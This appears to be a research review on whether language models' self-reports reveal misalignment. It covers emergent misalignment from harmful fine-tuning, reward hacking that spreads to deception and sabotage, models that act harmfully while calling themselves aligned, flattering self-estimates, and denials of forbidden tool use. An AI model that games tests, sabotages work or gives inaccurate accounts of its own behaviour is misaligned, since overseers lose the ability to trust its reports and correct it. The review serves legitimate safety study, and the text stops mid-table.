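Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer the questionnaire as 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so fine-tuning of any kind accounts for much of the change. If Costa and Vicente are right, a model's self-report might combine traits from several characters.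 It could still reveal that something was wrong but would be a poor guide to the actual flaw.

### Answers to "Who are you?"

A model that had adopted a single villain character should describe itself consistently. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times, checked whether each answer named the real model or its developer, and grouped answers with similar wording. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer, while most of the misaligned models gave dozens and often got their own identity wrong. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning broke up the Assistant's character without replacing it with a coherent villain.

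This test measures whether a model's account of its identity is stable, not whether its values are. A model could call itself by many different names and be consistently malicious. It can also keep its name while its moral self-description changes. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly most of the time, but Vaugrante and colleagues found that the full GPT-4.1 rated itself 0.59 for harmfulness after training on the same kind of data.

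That model's account of itself also became unstable when the researchers told it to reply in the form of a Python string, a piece of text inside code. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that misalignment is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. An auditor who asks only in plain English could miss a change that appears when the same question looks like a coding task.

Tagade and colleagues also tested whether confusion about identity contributes to misalignment. They showed models two summaries of a news article and trained them to pick the one they had written, but assigned the correct answer at random. Qwen and Seed models that received this training before or after harmful fine-tuning became more misaligned than models given only the harmful fine-tuning. The summaries contained no villain, so a weakened sense of identity may be enough to make misalignment worse.

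Self-descriptions can also affect behaviour. Tagade and colleagues took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They collected its statements about itself and fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on them. The new model became about as misaligned as the first, though it misbehaved more in simulated workplace tasks and less in conversation. Models' self-descriptions could therefore correlate with their behaviour partly because the descriptions shape it. However, the statements might also have transmitted the bad behaviour through patterns unrelated to their meaning, a known effect that the team mentions.

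### Bad habits without a bad character

Whether a habit turns a model into a villain seems to depend on what the habit implies about the model's character. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. A programming assistant might make a test report success without fixing the bug. Models that learned to do this also became deceptive and attempted sabotage. When the researchers presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, the models still learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment disappeared.

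This technique, called inoculation prompting, removes the link between cheating and a bad character, because a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions. The result supports the idea that broad misalignment spreads through learned associations. Similarly, training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when users had asked for the code.

Inoculation does not always remove the link fully. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences while telling it that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This reduced its misalignment when they tested it without that instruction, but some misalignment returned when they gave it instructions with a similar meaning. Adding the original model's descriptions of itself to the training data reduced this effect. With both methods, the model still learned some of the unpopular preferences but showed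 very little broad misalignment.

The worrying case for self-reports is a model that keeps a harmful habit but no longer associates it with villainy. If models describe themselves by matching stereotypes, an inoculated reward hacker should call itself honest and aligned while still cheating on tests. If it has introspective access, it should be able to say that it cheats. Asking the model about its cheating as well as its character would help distinguish these two explanations, unless it had learned to admit cheating from its training instructions.

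## Models that behave badly and call themselves aligned

Fine-tuning can also make a model broadly harmful without changing its claim to be aligned, even when no inoculation is used. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one kind of harmful data: insecure code, or bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. Three of the six became broadly harmful but still claimed to be aligned.

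To measure behaviour, the researchers adapted the harm test of Vaugrante and colleagues, with 350 questions about social groups, sensitive topics and risky plans. They counted how often the worst of ten answers scored above 3 on a harm scale from 1 to 5.

### Choosing between two descriptions

In the main self-report test, the model read descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and the other clearly misaligned, and said which it more closely resembled in its values and typical behaviour. Claude wrote the 150 pairs of descriptions, based on behaviour seen in the harm test. In one pair, the aligned system was cautious and gave balanced answers about gender, race and religion, while the misaligned one considered gender equality unnecessary because of innate biological differences.

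The finance, medical and sports models chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs. This fits their behaviour, since the worst of ten answers was harmful for 87% to 93% of questions. The code, security and legal models chose the aligned description every time, although their worst answers were harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of questions. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent-persona models and the second inverted-persona models. A developer relying on this test would have approved the security model, whose worst answers were harmful more often than those of any of the other five.

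The code model's self-report may have been mostly accurate. If each of its answers had a 10% chance of being harmful, a set of ten would include at least one harmful answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Such a model would resemble the aligned system more than the misaligned one. The code model may also have been only weakly misaligned. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), earlier work on the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families found emergent misalignment from insecure code only in versions specialised for programming, and Weckauff and colleagues used the general version. Neither explanation fits the security and legal models, which did harm about as often as the models that called themselves misaligned.

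Asking a model to choose between two stark descriptions tests which stereotype it judges itself closer to. The model can pass without any information about its particular flaw. Weckauff and colleagues also acknowledge that models may react to a description's surface features instead of identifying with the system it describes.

They repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found the same split, though a less sharp one:

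| Training data | Qwen chose misaligned description | Llama chose misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports | 96–100% | 81% |
| Medicine | 96–100% | 76% |
| Law | 0% | 14% |
| Security | 0% | 10% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% |

The Llama results cover only the fine-tuned models, so the legal model's 14% is hard to interpret. It could be an ordinary false alarm rate, since the unmodified Llama model that Cooney and colleagues questioned reported flaws it did not have slightly more often than that.

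### Recognising and rating their own answers

Another test showed the model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The original Qwen wrote each alternative to match the model's answer in length and style, but made it harmless if the model's answer was harmful, and vice versa.

The finance, sports and medical models picked their own highly harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but picked their own harmless answers no more often than chance. The code model picked its harmless answers 97% of the time and its highly harmful ones only 14%. The security and legal models showed the same pattern as the code model. The split was again weaker in Llama, where the finance model picked 90% of its highly harmful answers and the legal model picked 41%.

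A model could get similar scores without recognising its own writing, by always choosing the harmful answer or always choosing the harmless one. Results from Tagade and colleagues suggest this happened. After fine-tuning on bad financial or medical advice, their Qwen 2.5 32B models could tell their own news summaries from Claude's only about as well as chance. The recognition test therefore nearly repeats the first test, with sample answers in place of descriptions, and adds little independent evidence.

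It does suggest that even the confessing models had a crude picture of themselves. They rejected many harmless answers they had given, much as the code model rejected its harmful ones. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since a model that usually answers a question harmfully will occasionally give a harmless answer. But a model with detailed information about its tendencies should have recognised its harmless answers more often than chance.

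Seeing their own answers first only slightly improved the models' predictions of those answers' harm scores. Inverted-persona and coherent-persona models guessed towards the middle of the scale to much the same degree. If the inverted-persona models had called themselves aligned because they saw nothing wrong with prejudice or dangerous advice, they should have rated their harmful answers more leniently than the coherent-persona models did. All six models made similar errors when rating other models' answers, so the errors probably reflect poor judgement of harm in general more than poor self-knowledge.

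### How the format of the question matters

The inverted-persona models rated themselves less than fully aligned in at least one format. Weckauff and colleagues reused the GPT-4.1 study's self-assessment, which is scored from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The original Qwen scored 0.04, while the code, security and legal models scored between 0.28 and 0.41. A developer who gave this test before and after fine-tuning would have noticed a change in all three.

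A choice between two descriptions shows only which one fits the model better. If a model is a third of the way from aligned to misaligned and always picks the closer description, it will pick the aligned one every time. The scoring could hide more misalignment, because the team took the majority choice from ten runs of each pair. A model that chose the misaligned description in 10% of single runs would probably still have scored zero.

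However, a model could score around 0.3 without admitting to moderate misalignment. The score averages the four formats described earlier, and only two of them, the number and the rating scale, allow intermediate answers. A model that fully confessed in one format and denied everything in the other three would score 0.25.

Ambiguous answers can also raise the average score. Vaugrante and colleagues score an ambiguous answer in the word or language format as 0.5, so a model that gave only ambiguous answers there and rated itself perfectly aligned on both scales would also score 0.25. Their code models often produced irrelevant output, such as coding instructions. Separate scores for each format would show how much of the shift in Qwen was a real change in self-description.

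Graded questions are not always more revealing either. Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia models confessed strongly when choosing between two words and most weakly when giving a number. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers correlated 0.22 with their behaviour when they compared two situations and 0.04 when they described themselves directly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured the same traits with direct statements and with imagined scenarios, and the two sets of scores were almost unrelated. A short review in *GYROval* (2026) reports disagreement over whether forced choices strengthen or weaken the tendencies researchers measure.

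The content of the options may matter more than whether the answer is a word or a number. "Misaligned" is a technical label that a model could accept without agreeing that it opposes gender equality. A description such as "polite but unreliable on legal advice" might have fit the legal model better than either of the two options it was given.

A developer could not have identified the flaw from any of these formats. A misalignment score of 0.4 does not show that a model gives bad legal advice. None of the tests included a question about how sound the legal model's advice was, so it is unknown whether the model could have described its bad advice while still calling itself aligned.

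### Behaviour and self-description inside the network

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for an internal reason why behaviour and self-description might differ. A network's activity at any moment is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers subtracted the average activity during harmless answers from the average during harmful ones, which gave them a direction for harmful behaviour. They used the same method to find a direction for self-assessment, comparing answers in which the model rated itself misaligned with answers in which it rated itself aligned.

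They then compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. It was close to 0 in every model, so moving the network's activity towards harmful behaviour would by itself do little to move it towards a confession. Simple classifiers trained to recognise harmful answers from this activity could not reliably recognise confessions, and vice versa.

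This separation would allow fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour without changing its self-description to the same degree. But it cannot explain why only some of the models denied being misaligned, because the directions were also nearly orthogonal in the finance model, whose self-description closely matched its behaviour.

The finding may also be partly due to the method, and the paper calls it preliminary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost orthogonal. The team averaged activity over the whole answer, so the self-assessment direction may partly represent the words in it, such as the number 5 or a sentence in German. The harmful-behaviour direction came from ordinary replies to provocative questions, and a shared cause could be hard to see in such different kinds of text.

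A training experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's self-description can change separately from its behavior. Weckauff and colleagues first trained Qwen on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then on harmful financial, medical or sports advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers at almost the same rate.

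OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* suggests one way a model's behavior could differ from its self-description. It found that in emergent misalignment, some helpful-assistant features become less active while misaligned-persona features become more active, and that strengthening some of the weakened features could realign the models. Some datasets might strengthen the misaligned-persona features while leaving most of the helpful-assistant features intact. The resulting model could do harm and still describe itself as a helpful assistant. Measuring both sets of features in coherent-persona and inverted-persona models would test this idea.

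### Whether the training data explain the split

Stereotype matching can explain the split if the code, security and legal data look less villainous than the finance, medical and sports data. This is plausible for code. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), typical examples in the bad-medical dataset include telling diabetics to skip insulin, while those in the insecure-code dataset have flaws such as passwords written into the program. The medical advice sounds malicious, but a careless programmer could have written the code.

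The explanation works less well for the other datasets. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of bad financial advice, possibly not the same one, as "subtly risky". Its suggestions, such as putting emergency savings into volatile assets, are ones an overconfident friend might make. Crooked lawyers are at least as common in fiction as people who give dangerous advice about sports, yet the sports model called itself misaligned and the legal model did not.

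The security and legal models also behaved too badly for this explanation to hold. The legal model gave harmful answers to 92% of questions, most of which had nothing to do with law. Under the persona selection model, legal data too bland to suggest a malicious character should not have had that effect.

One reply is that the legal data suggested a villain who believes he is good. Such villains are common in fiction, and one would do harm while sincerely calling himself aligned. But if a villain may either confess or deny, stereotype matching can't predict what a villainous model will say about itself unless the theory specifies in advance which data lead to which kind of villain.

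The code model could also be playing a villain who lies, which would fit its training on code with undisclosed security holes. But a model lying to appear aligned should have hidden its prejudices when asked about social groups and rated itself fully aligned on the scales.

The same data can also lead different models to describe themselves differently. After training on insecure code, the full GPT-4.1 scored 0.59 on the aligned-to-misaligned scale, while the mini and nano versions scored 0.35 and 0.25. The training data looked equally villainous for all three, so the model itself must matter too.

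### Other explanations for the split

The split between coherent and inverted personas exactly follows the source of the data. The finance, medical and sports datasets came from one earlier project, the legal and security datasets from another, and the insecure code from a third. Some difference between the projects' examples, such as length or tone, could explain the split, in which case the subject of the advice might not matter.

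The format of the training data may explain the code model's results. Li and colleagues found that models represent the finance, medical and sports data similarly, but insecure code very differently. In Olmo, the internal directions for misalignment from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical and insecure code training had one of −0.04. Suppressing the code model's direction in the medical model increased its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas suppressing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

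Insecure code therefore seems to produce misalignment in a different way. That conclusion is harder to extend to the legal and security models, because in Weckauff and colleagues' Qwen experiments, those models' directions for harmful behaviour were similar to the medical model's, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.72.

The switch may also be partial, as discussed earlier, with the villain appearing only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned replies to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When it was instructed to write its answers as a Python string, the figure rose to 25%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes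 and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned replies 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

The legal model's villain persona might similarly fail to appear when the model chooses between two descriptions, because that task is nothing like giving legal advice. But the finance model chose the misaligned description even though the task is nothing like giving financial advice either. Conditional misalignment can therefore explain the split only if some datasets tie the villain persona more closely to their own subject than others do. It would be easy to check this by asking the legal model about its character during a legal consultation, and the code model during a programming task.

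Costa and Vicente propose that the model's ability to keep characters distinct is damaged, but this fits these results less well. Such damage should make self-descriptions unstable, yet the Qwen models chose the same kind of description almost every time. The inverted-persona models may have kept the standard self-description of an AI assistant, though this doesn't explain why the other three lost it.

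### Rating the data independently

Weckauff and colleagues say they do not know which properties of the data cause the split. To test the stereotype explanation, raters would need to judge how villainous each dataset looks without knowing how the resulting models describe themselves. They could read random examples and rate how strongly each suggests a malicious author. They should rate harmfulness separately, because an honest mistake about a drug dose can be deadly without sounding evil.

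Such ratings seem feasible. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that an AI judge's ratings of prompts predicted which ones would produce more misalignment after fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored each example of bad career advice with an automated harm rating and an estimate of how much it contributed to misalignment. A model trained on all the examples gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time. Removing the fifth of the examples with the lowest estimated contribution raised this to almost 55%, while removing the fifth rated least harmful raised it only to about 47%.

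Harm ratings therefore capture only part of an example's influence. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differ between models, so a rating that predicts Qwen's self-descriptions might not predict Llama's. Their experiments measured misaligned replies, not self-descriptions, so a separate test is needed to show whether villainous examples are also the ones that lead a model to describe itself as misaligned.

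Six datasets are too few for this test. There are 20 ways to divide six datasets into two groups of three, so an irrelevant property has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking the three coherent-persona datasets above the other three. Someone who tried enough properties would probably find one that fit by chance. Weckauff and colleagues also trained with only one random seed, so the results do not show how much self-descriptions vary between training runs on the same data.

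Wang and colleagues have made datasets that would suit a larger test. They used one process to generate 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including law, health and personal finance, with obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each request. Models trained on the different kinds of bad advice became misaligned to a similar degree. Repeating the self-report tests on such models would show whether the legal models still call themselves aligned when their training data come from the same source as the other models' data.

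A more direct test would change only how villainous the training data look. Researchers could rewrite the bad legal advice to make the adviser seem pleased to harm the client, keeping every legal error the same. They could also make the bad financial advice sound like a well-meaning friend's honest mistakes. Stereotype matching predicts that a model trained on the new legal data would be more likely to call itself misaligned, and one trained on the new financial data less likely, even if both still gave equally harmful advice.

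## Self-descriptions that fit any AI assistant

The security and legal models that gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned may have been repeating a different stereotype, the generic well-behaved assistant that models learn about from text.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, released in September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar looked for this in ordinary models with no planted flaw. They ran nine behavioural tests on six small and mid-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested the last three with reasoning on and with it off, for a total of twelve configurations. The tests covered behaviour such as giving in to a mistaken user, lying under pressure and blackmail. They also asked each model how often it would do these things and compared its answers with the measured rates.

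### Asking a model how often it gives in

The sycophancy test uses multiple-choice exam questions from many school and university subjects. The model answers a question, and the user insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

The model also had to predict this rate for each subject, as the number of times it would change its answer in 100 similar situations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A high score means that the model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

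Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so it scored zero. Across all models and tests, the average correlation for direct self-reports like this was only 0.04.

The models may have done badly because the question was vague, so the researchers showed them the exact test questions and asked them to predict their own response to each one. This raised the average to 0.24. That score could reflect modest self-knowledge, but a model could also reach it by recognising which answers any AI assistant would be likely to abandon. For example, an answer about an obscure point of tax law is easier to abandon than one about the boiling point of water.

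To separate these possibilities, Blandfort and Pawar made predictions that did not depend on the model's view of itself. They asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general". They also used the average of other models' answers about themselves as a prediction for this one, and did the same with the average of those models' measured behaviour, which requires no questions.

| Source of the prediction | Sycophancy | All nine tests |
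|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, from a description | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the models were using information about themselves.

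The 0.35 for other models' answers is harder to interpret, because an average of several answers is less noisy than a single answer. The average could correlate more strongly with a model's behaviour than the model's own answers do, even if every model knew itself slightly better than the others did. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately and tests them against its own behaviour and that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, a difference of 0.02.

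### How much there was to know

If all models behaved identically, a description of AI assistants in general would be a perfect self-description. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.4 and c is 0.8, the share is 0.75.

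The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so failing to show self-knowledge there means little. The share was about 0.97 for a test in which the model works for an airline and customers press it to break the rules. But the models saw only the opening of each long conversation when they made their predictions, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee.

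The test of demographic bias is more informative. It checks, for example, whether a loan decision depends on the applicant's race or age. About three quarters of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and the model was given all the information it needed to make a prediction. The score was 0.26 both for questions about the model itself and for questions about AI agents in general.

Models given records of their own behaviour could describe themselves fairly well, but no better than other models given the same records. From its measured rates in some situations, a model predicted its rates in the others with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same data. Claude may be a better reader, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. They predicted their own behaviour no better than the other models' (0.24 against 0.25).

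### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself does change its answer in one respect, by making it more favorable. On the six tests where a high rate is bad, models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. When models were shown the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. Models also estimated higher exam accuracy for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they had planned.

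Models' estimates for themselves can be more accurate than their estimates for AI agents in general, even when they are more flattering. On reward hacking, their estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Over all nine tests, the typical error was about the same for both questions (25 and 27 points), but models' estimates for themselves averaged 19 points too low, compared with 7 for AI agents in general.

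When only the subject of the question changed, from the model itself to AI agents in general, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72% to 49%. The wording may explain part of this shift. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, and a model can answer "never" as a person might say they would never lie to a friend.

Models denied a fault more firmly when the question described it more plainly. A Gemini model estimated its rate of reward hacking at 75% when the description was vague, but at zero when the question described it as picking a wrong answer for points.

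The models could have known their real rates and lied about them. To let models report a behaviour without admitting to it directly, Blandfort and Pawar gave some of them lists of behaviours and asked only how many they would engage in. Comparing the answers for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour gives the reported rate for that behaviour. These rates did not correlate with actual behaviour. This makes it less likely that the models were hiding what they knew, though the researchers accept that they cannot fully rule out strategic answers.

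Other work has found that models describe themselves too favourably. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models claimed to be altruistic 77.5% of the time on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of them overstated their altruism by more than 5 percentage points.

Self-reports are also a poor way to compare models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 151 people rated samples of the models' replies for traits such as caution and wordiness. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of AI judges but only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but people rated it slightly more cautious than average. Self-descriptions matched the ratings best for wordiness, with a correlation of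 0.40. The paper suggests that post-training may teach models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.

### Earlier evidence of self-knowledge

The results appear to contradict *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that models can learn about themselves by introspection. The study asked models about replies they had not yet written. One question gives the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

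Untrained models were poor at this, so the team fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of examples about the first. If the examples contained everything needed for the predictions, the second model should have done as well. It did much worse:

| Model to be predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
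| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the other model did, so the advantage cannot come from one of them being more capable. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The team also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

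Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing what they would reply and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same about Llama.

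Blandfort and Pawar consider their own control, the measured behaviour of other models, stronger than a second model trained to imitate the first. A second model trained on a limited number of examples may lose because it imitates poorly, which would make the first model look more self-aware than it is. The measured behaviour of other models avoids this problem because it does not depend on successful imitation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a related objection by Song and colleagues, who think a model should have to beat any method available to an outsider that takes as little compute.

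But the two studies also measure different abilities. Binder and colleagues asked about the next reply to one prompt, and Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the earlier training on Llama 3.3 70B, its accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and actual rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

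One possible explanation is that a model's activity during a single conversation doesn't represent patterns across many conversations, such as how often it gives in on law questions. While the model processes a prompt, its activity already contains information about the reply, and training can teach it to report that information. But if this explanation is right, the model could learn to simulate its next reply perfectly and still not know its own habits.

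Later attempts to find privileged self-knowledge have had mixed results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models no better at judging their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than that of other models.

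*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the other side. In the study, 18 models made decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Another model then predicted what each would decide in a similar case. The predictor made between 11% and 37% fewer errors when it read the explanation. Explanations from other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger.

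A model may not need to examine its own processing to write such an explanation. If it has learned that age matters a lot in heart disease, this will affect both its diagnosis and its explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes Binder and colleagues' result to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. Even so, such explanations could help a developer find a bad criterion behind a particular decision. Developers should treat them with care, since 5% to 15% of them misled every model that tried to use them.

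### What the standard answer hides

A self-description that fits any AI assistant leaves out what makes a particular model different, including a subtle flaw. Suppose that typical assistants overpraise 20% of weak essays and a particular tutoring model overpraises 60%. If the tutor reports the typical figure minus 15 points of favorable bias, its self-report will be 5%. A tutoring model without the flaw would also report 5%, so a developer could not tell from their answers which model had the flaw.

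Comparing a model's answer about itself with its answer about AI agents in general does not reveal how its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar subtracted one answer from the other and checked whether the result correlated with the difference between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models. In four versions of this comparison, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05.

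A true answer can be just as uninformative. In one test, an agent under pressure can use a forbidden tool to finish its task. Every model said it would never do so. This was true of GPT-5.5, which never used the tool, but models that did use it, some of them often, gave the same denial.

The argument from stereotype matching predicts that models will miss flaws for which no character exists, but the assistant stereotype can hide well-known flaws too. People have written a great deal about sycophantic chatbots, and a model could easily describe one, yet Llama said that it would never give in.

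This cannot fully explain self-reports, however, because some fine-tuned models do call themselves harmful. Perhaps the assistant's self-description is a default that fine-tuning replaces only when it pushes the model far enough towards another character. Asking models about themselves would then expose those that had lost the default and miss those whose flaws were too mild to displace it. But the legal and security models show that whether a model keeps the default does not depend only on how harmful it is.

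When direct measurement is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend relying on the measured behaviour of a similar model or on the answer to a question about AI agents in general. Either method can give a reasonable forecast for an ordinary model but would miss a flaw unique to one model, so a developer looking for such a flaw still has to test that model.

### How far the result reaches

Knowing a habit is easier than ranking the situations in which it appears. People may know that they give in to pushy colleagues without knowing whether they do so more often over history or chemistry. An admission like "I tend to give in" would be useful to a developer, but the correlations do not measure this general self-knowledge. The overall levels that models reported do not suggest that they have it, either. Models' self-reports underestimated their sycophancy by about as much as the average of other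 models' self-reports did.

When models could see the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little information beyond the other models' average behaviour (partial correlation 0.12). This may reflect self-knowledge or a good reading of the questions. An early hint that self-knowledge was concentrated in two of the tests disappeared in the final data.

The evidence on larger models is less precise. Self-reports from the three frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This gain is not statistically detectable, but the interval includes improvements large enough to matter in practice. The comparison used only four of the nine tests, partly because some frontier models misbehaved so rarely on the others that there was nothing to rank. Across all twelve entries, models with better exam scores tended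 to give more accurate self-reports, but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

The main limit of this evidence for judging misalignment is that nobody had given these models an unusual disposition. Ordinary assistants have similar training and often behave alike, so a generic self-description is nearly as accurate as a specific one. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of one habit may leave it with information about that habit that it can report. Experiments with randomly chosen preferences can test this.

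## Reports of preferences that no stereotype supplies

In 2025, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues gave models preferences made of random numbers, so no character in human writing, villainous or helpful, could have supplied accurate reports of them. Singh and colleagues, who doubt most claims that models can introspect, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in research on model introspection.

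The researchers set up 100 imaginary choosers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo. Each chooser faced one type of decision, between two options that differed in five measurable attributes. For each chooser, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute. A chooser with a positive weight on an attribute wants more of it, one with a negative weight wants less, and one with a weight near zero hardly cares.

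The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, 50 for each chooser. Each example contained the two options and the letter of the preferred one, but never the weights. To get a self-report, the team asked the model in a new conversation how heavily it had weighted each of the five attributes, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model could not infer the weights from its own choices because none of them were in the conversation.

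### One chooser worked through

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design and asked models, among other things, to imagine being Prometheus choosing a hotel. The five attributes below are theirs, but the ranges, weights and hotels are made up for illustration. Each hotel's score is the sum, over the five attributes, of:

weight × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

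The chooser prefers the hotel with the higher total.

| Attribute and range | Weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to city centre (0–10 miles) | 60 | 8 | 3 | 48 | 18 |
| Room size (200–600 square feet) | −100 | 500 | 300 | −75 | −25 |
| Guest rating (1–5 stars) | 20 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Noise (30–70 decibels) | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Age of building (0–50 years) | −40 | 5 | 20 | −4 | −16 |
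| Total | | | | 4 | 47 |

The answer in the training example would therefore be "B", although most travellers would probably prefer the bigger, quieter and better-rated hotel A. From 50 examples like this, the model has to learn that this Prometheus likes noise and small rooms.

Training may not produce exactly the intended weights, so the researchers also estimate the weights that the model actually learned. They give it new pairs of hotels and fit a logistic regression, which finds the five weights that best predict its choices. They then calculate the correlation between these learned weights and the ones the model reports. Here are two possible reports from a model that learned the preferences slightly imperfectly:

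| Attribute | Learned weight | Partly accurate report | Common-sense report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to city centre | 50 | 20 | −60 |
| Room size | −100 | −50 | 50 |
| Guest rating | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Noise | 70 | −10 | −70 |
| Age of building | −30 | 30 | −30 |
| Correlation with learned weights | | 0.52 | −0.51 |

The partly accurate report has the right direction for three of five attributes. The common-sense report describes an ordinary traveller and is wrong about distance, room size and noise.

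A correlation of 0.52 for one chooser could easily be luck because there are only five numbers to compare. Plunkett and colleagues published correlations across all 500 attributes of the 100 choosers, and with that many attributes, a correlation of 0.5 would almost never arise by chance.

### What GPT-4o reported

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
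| Learned weights and the untuned model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
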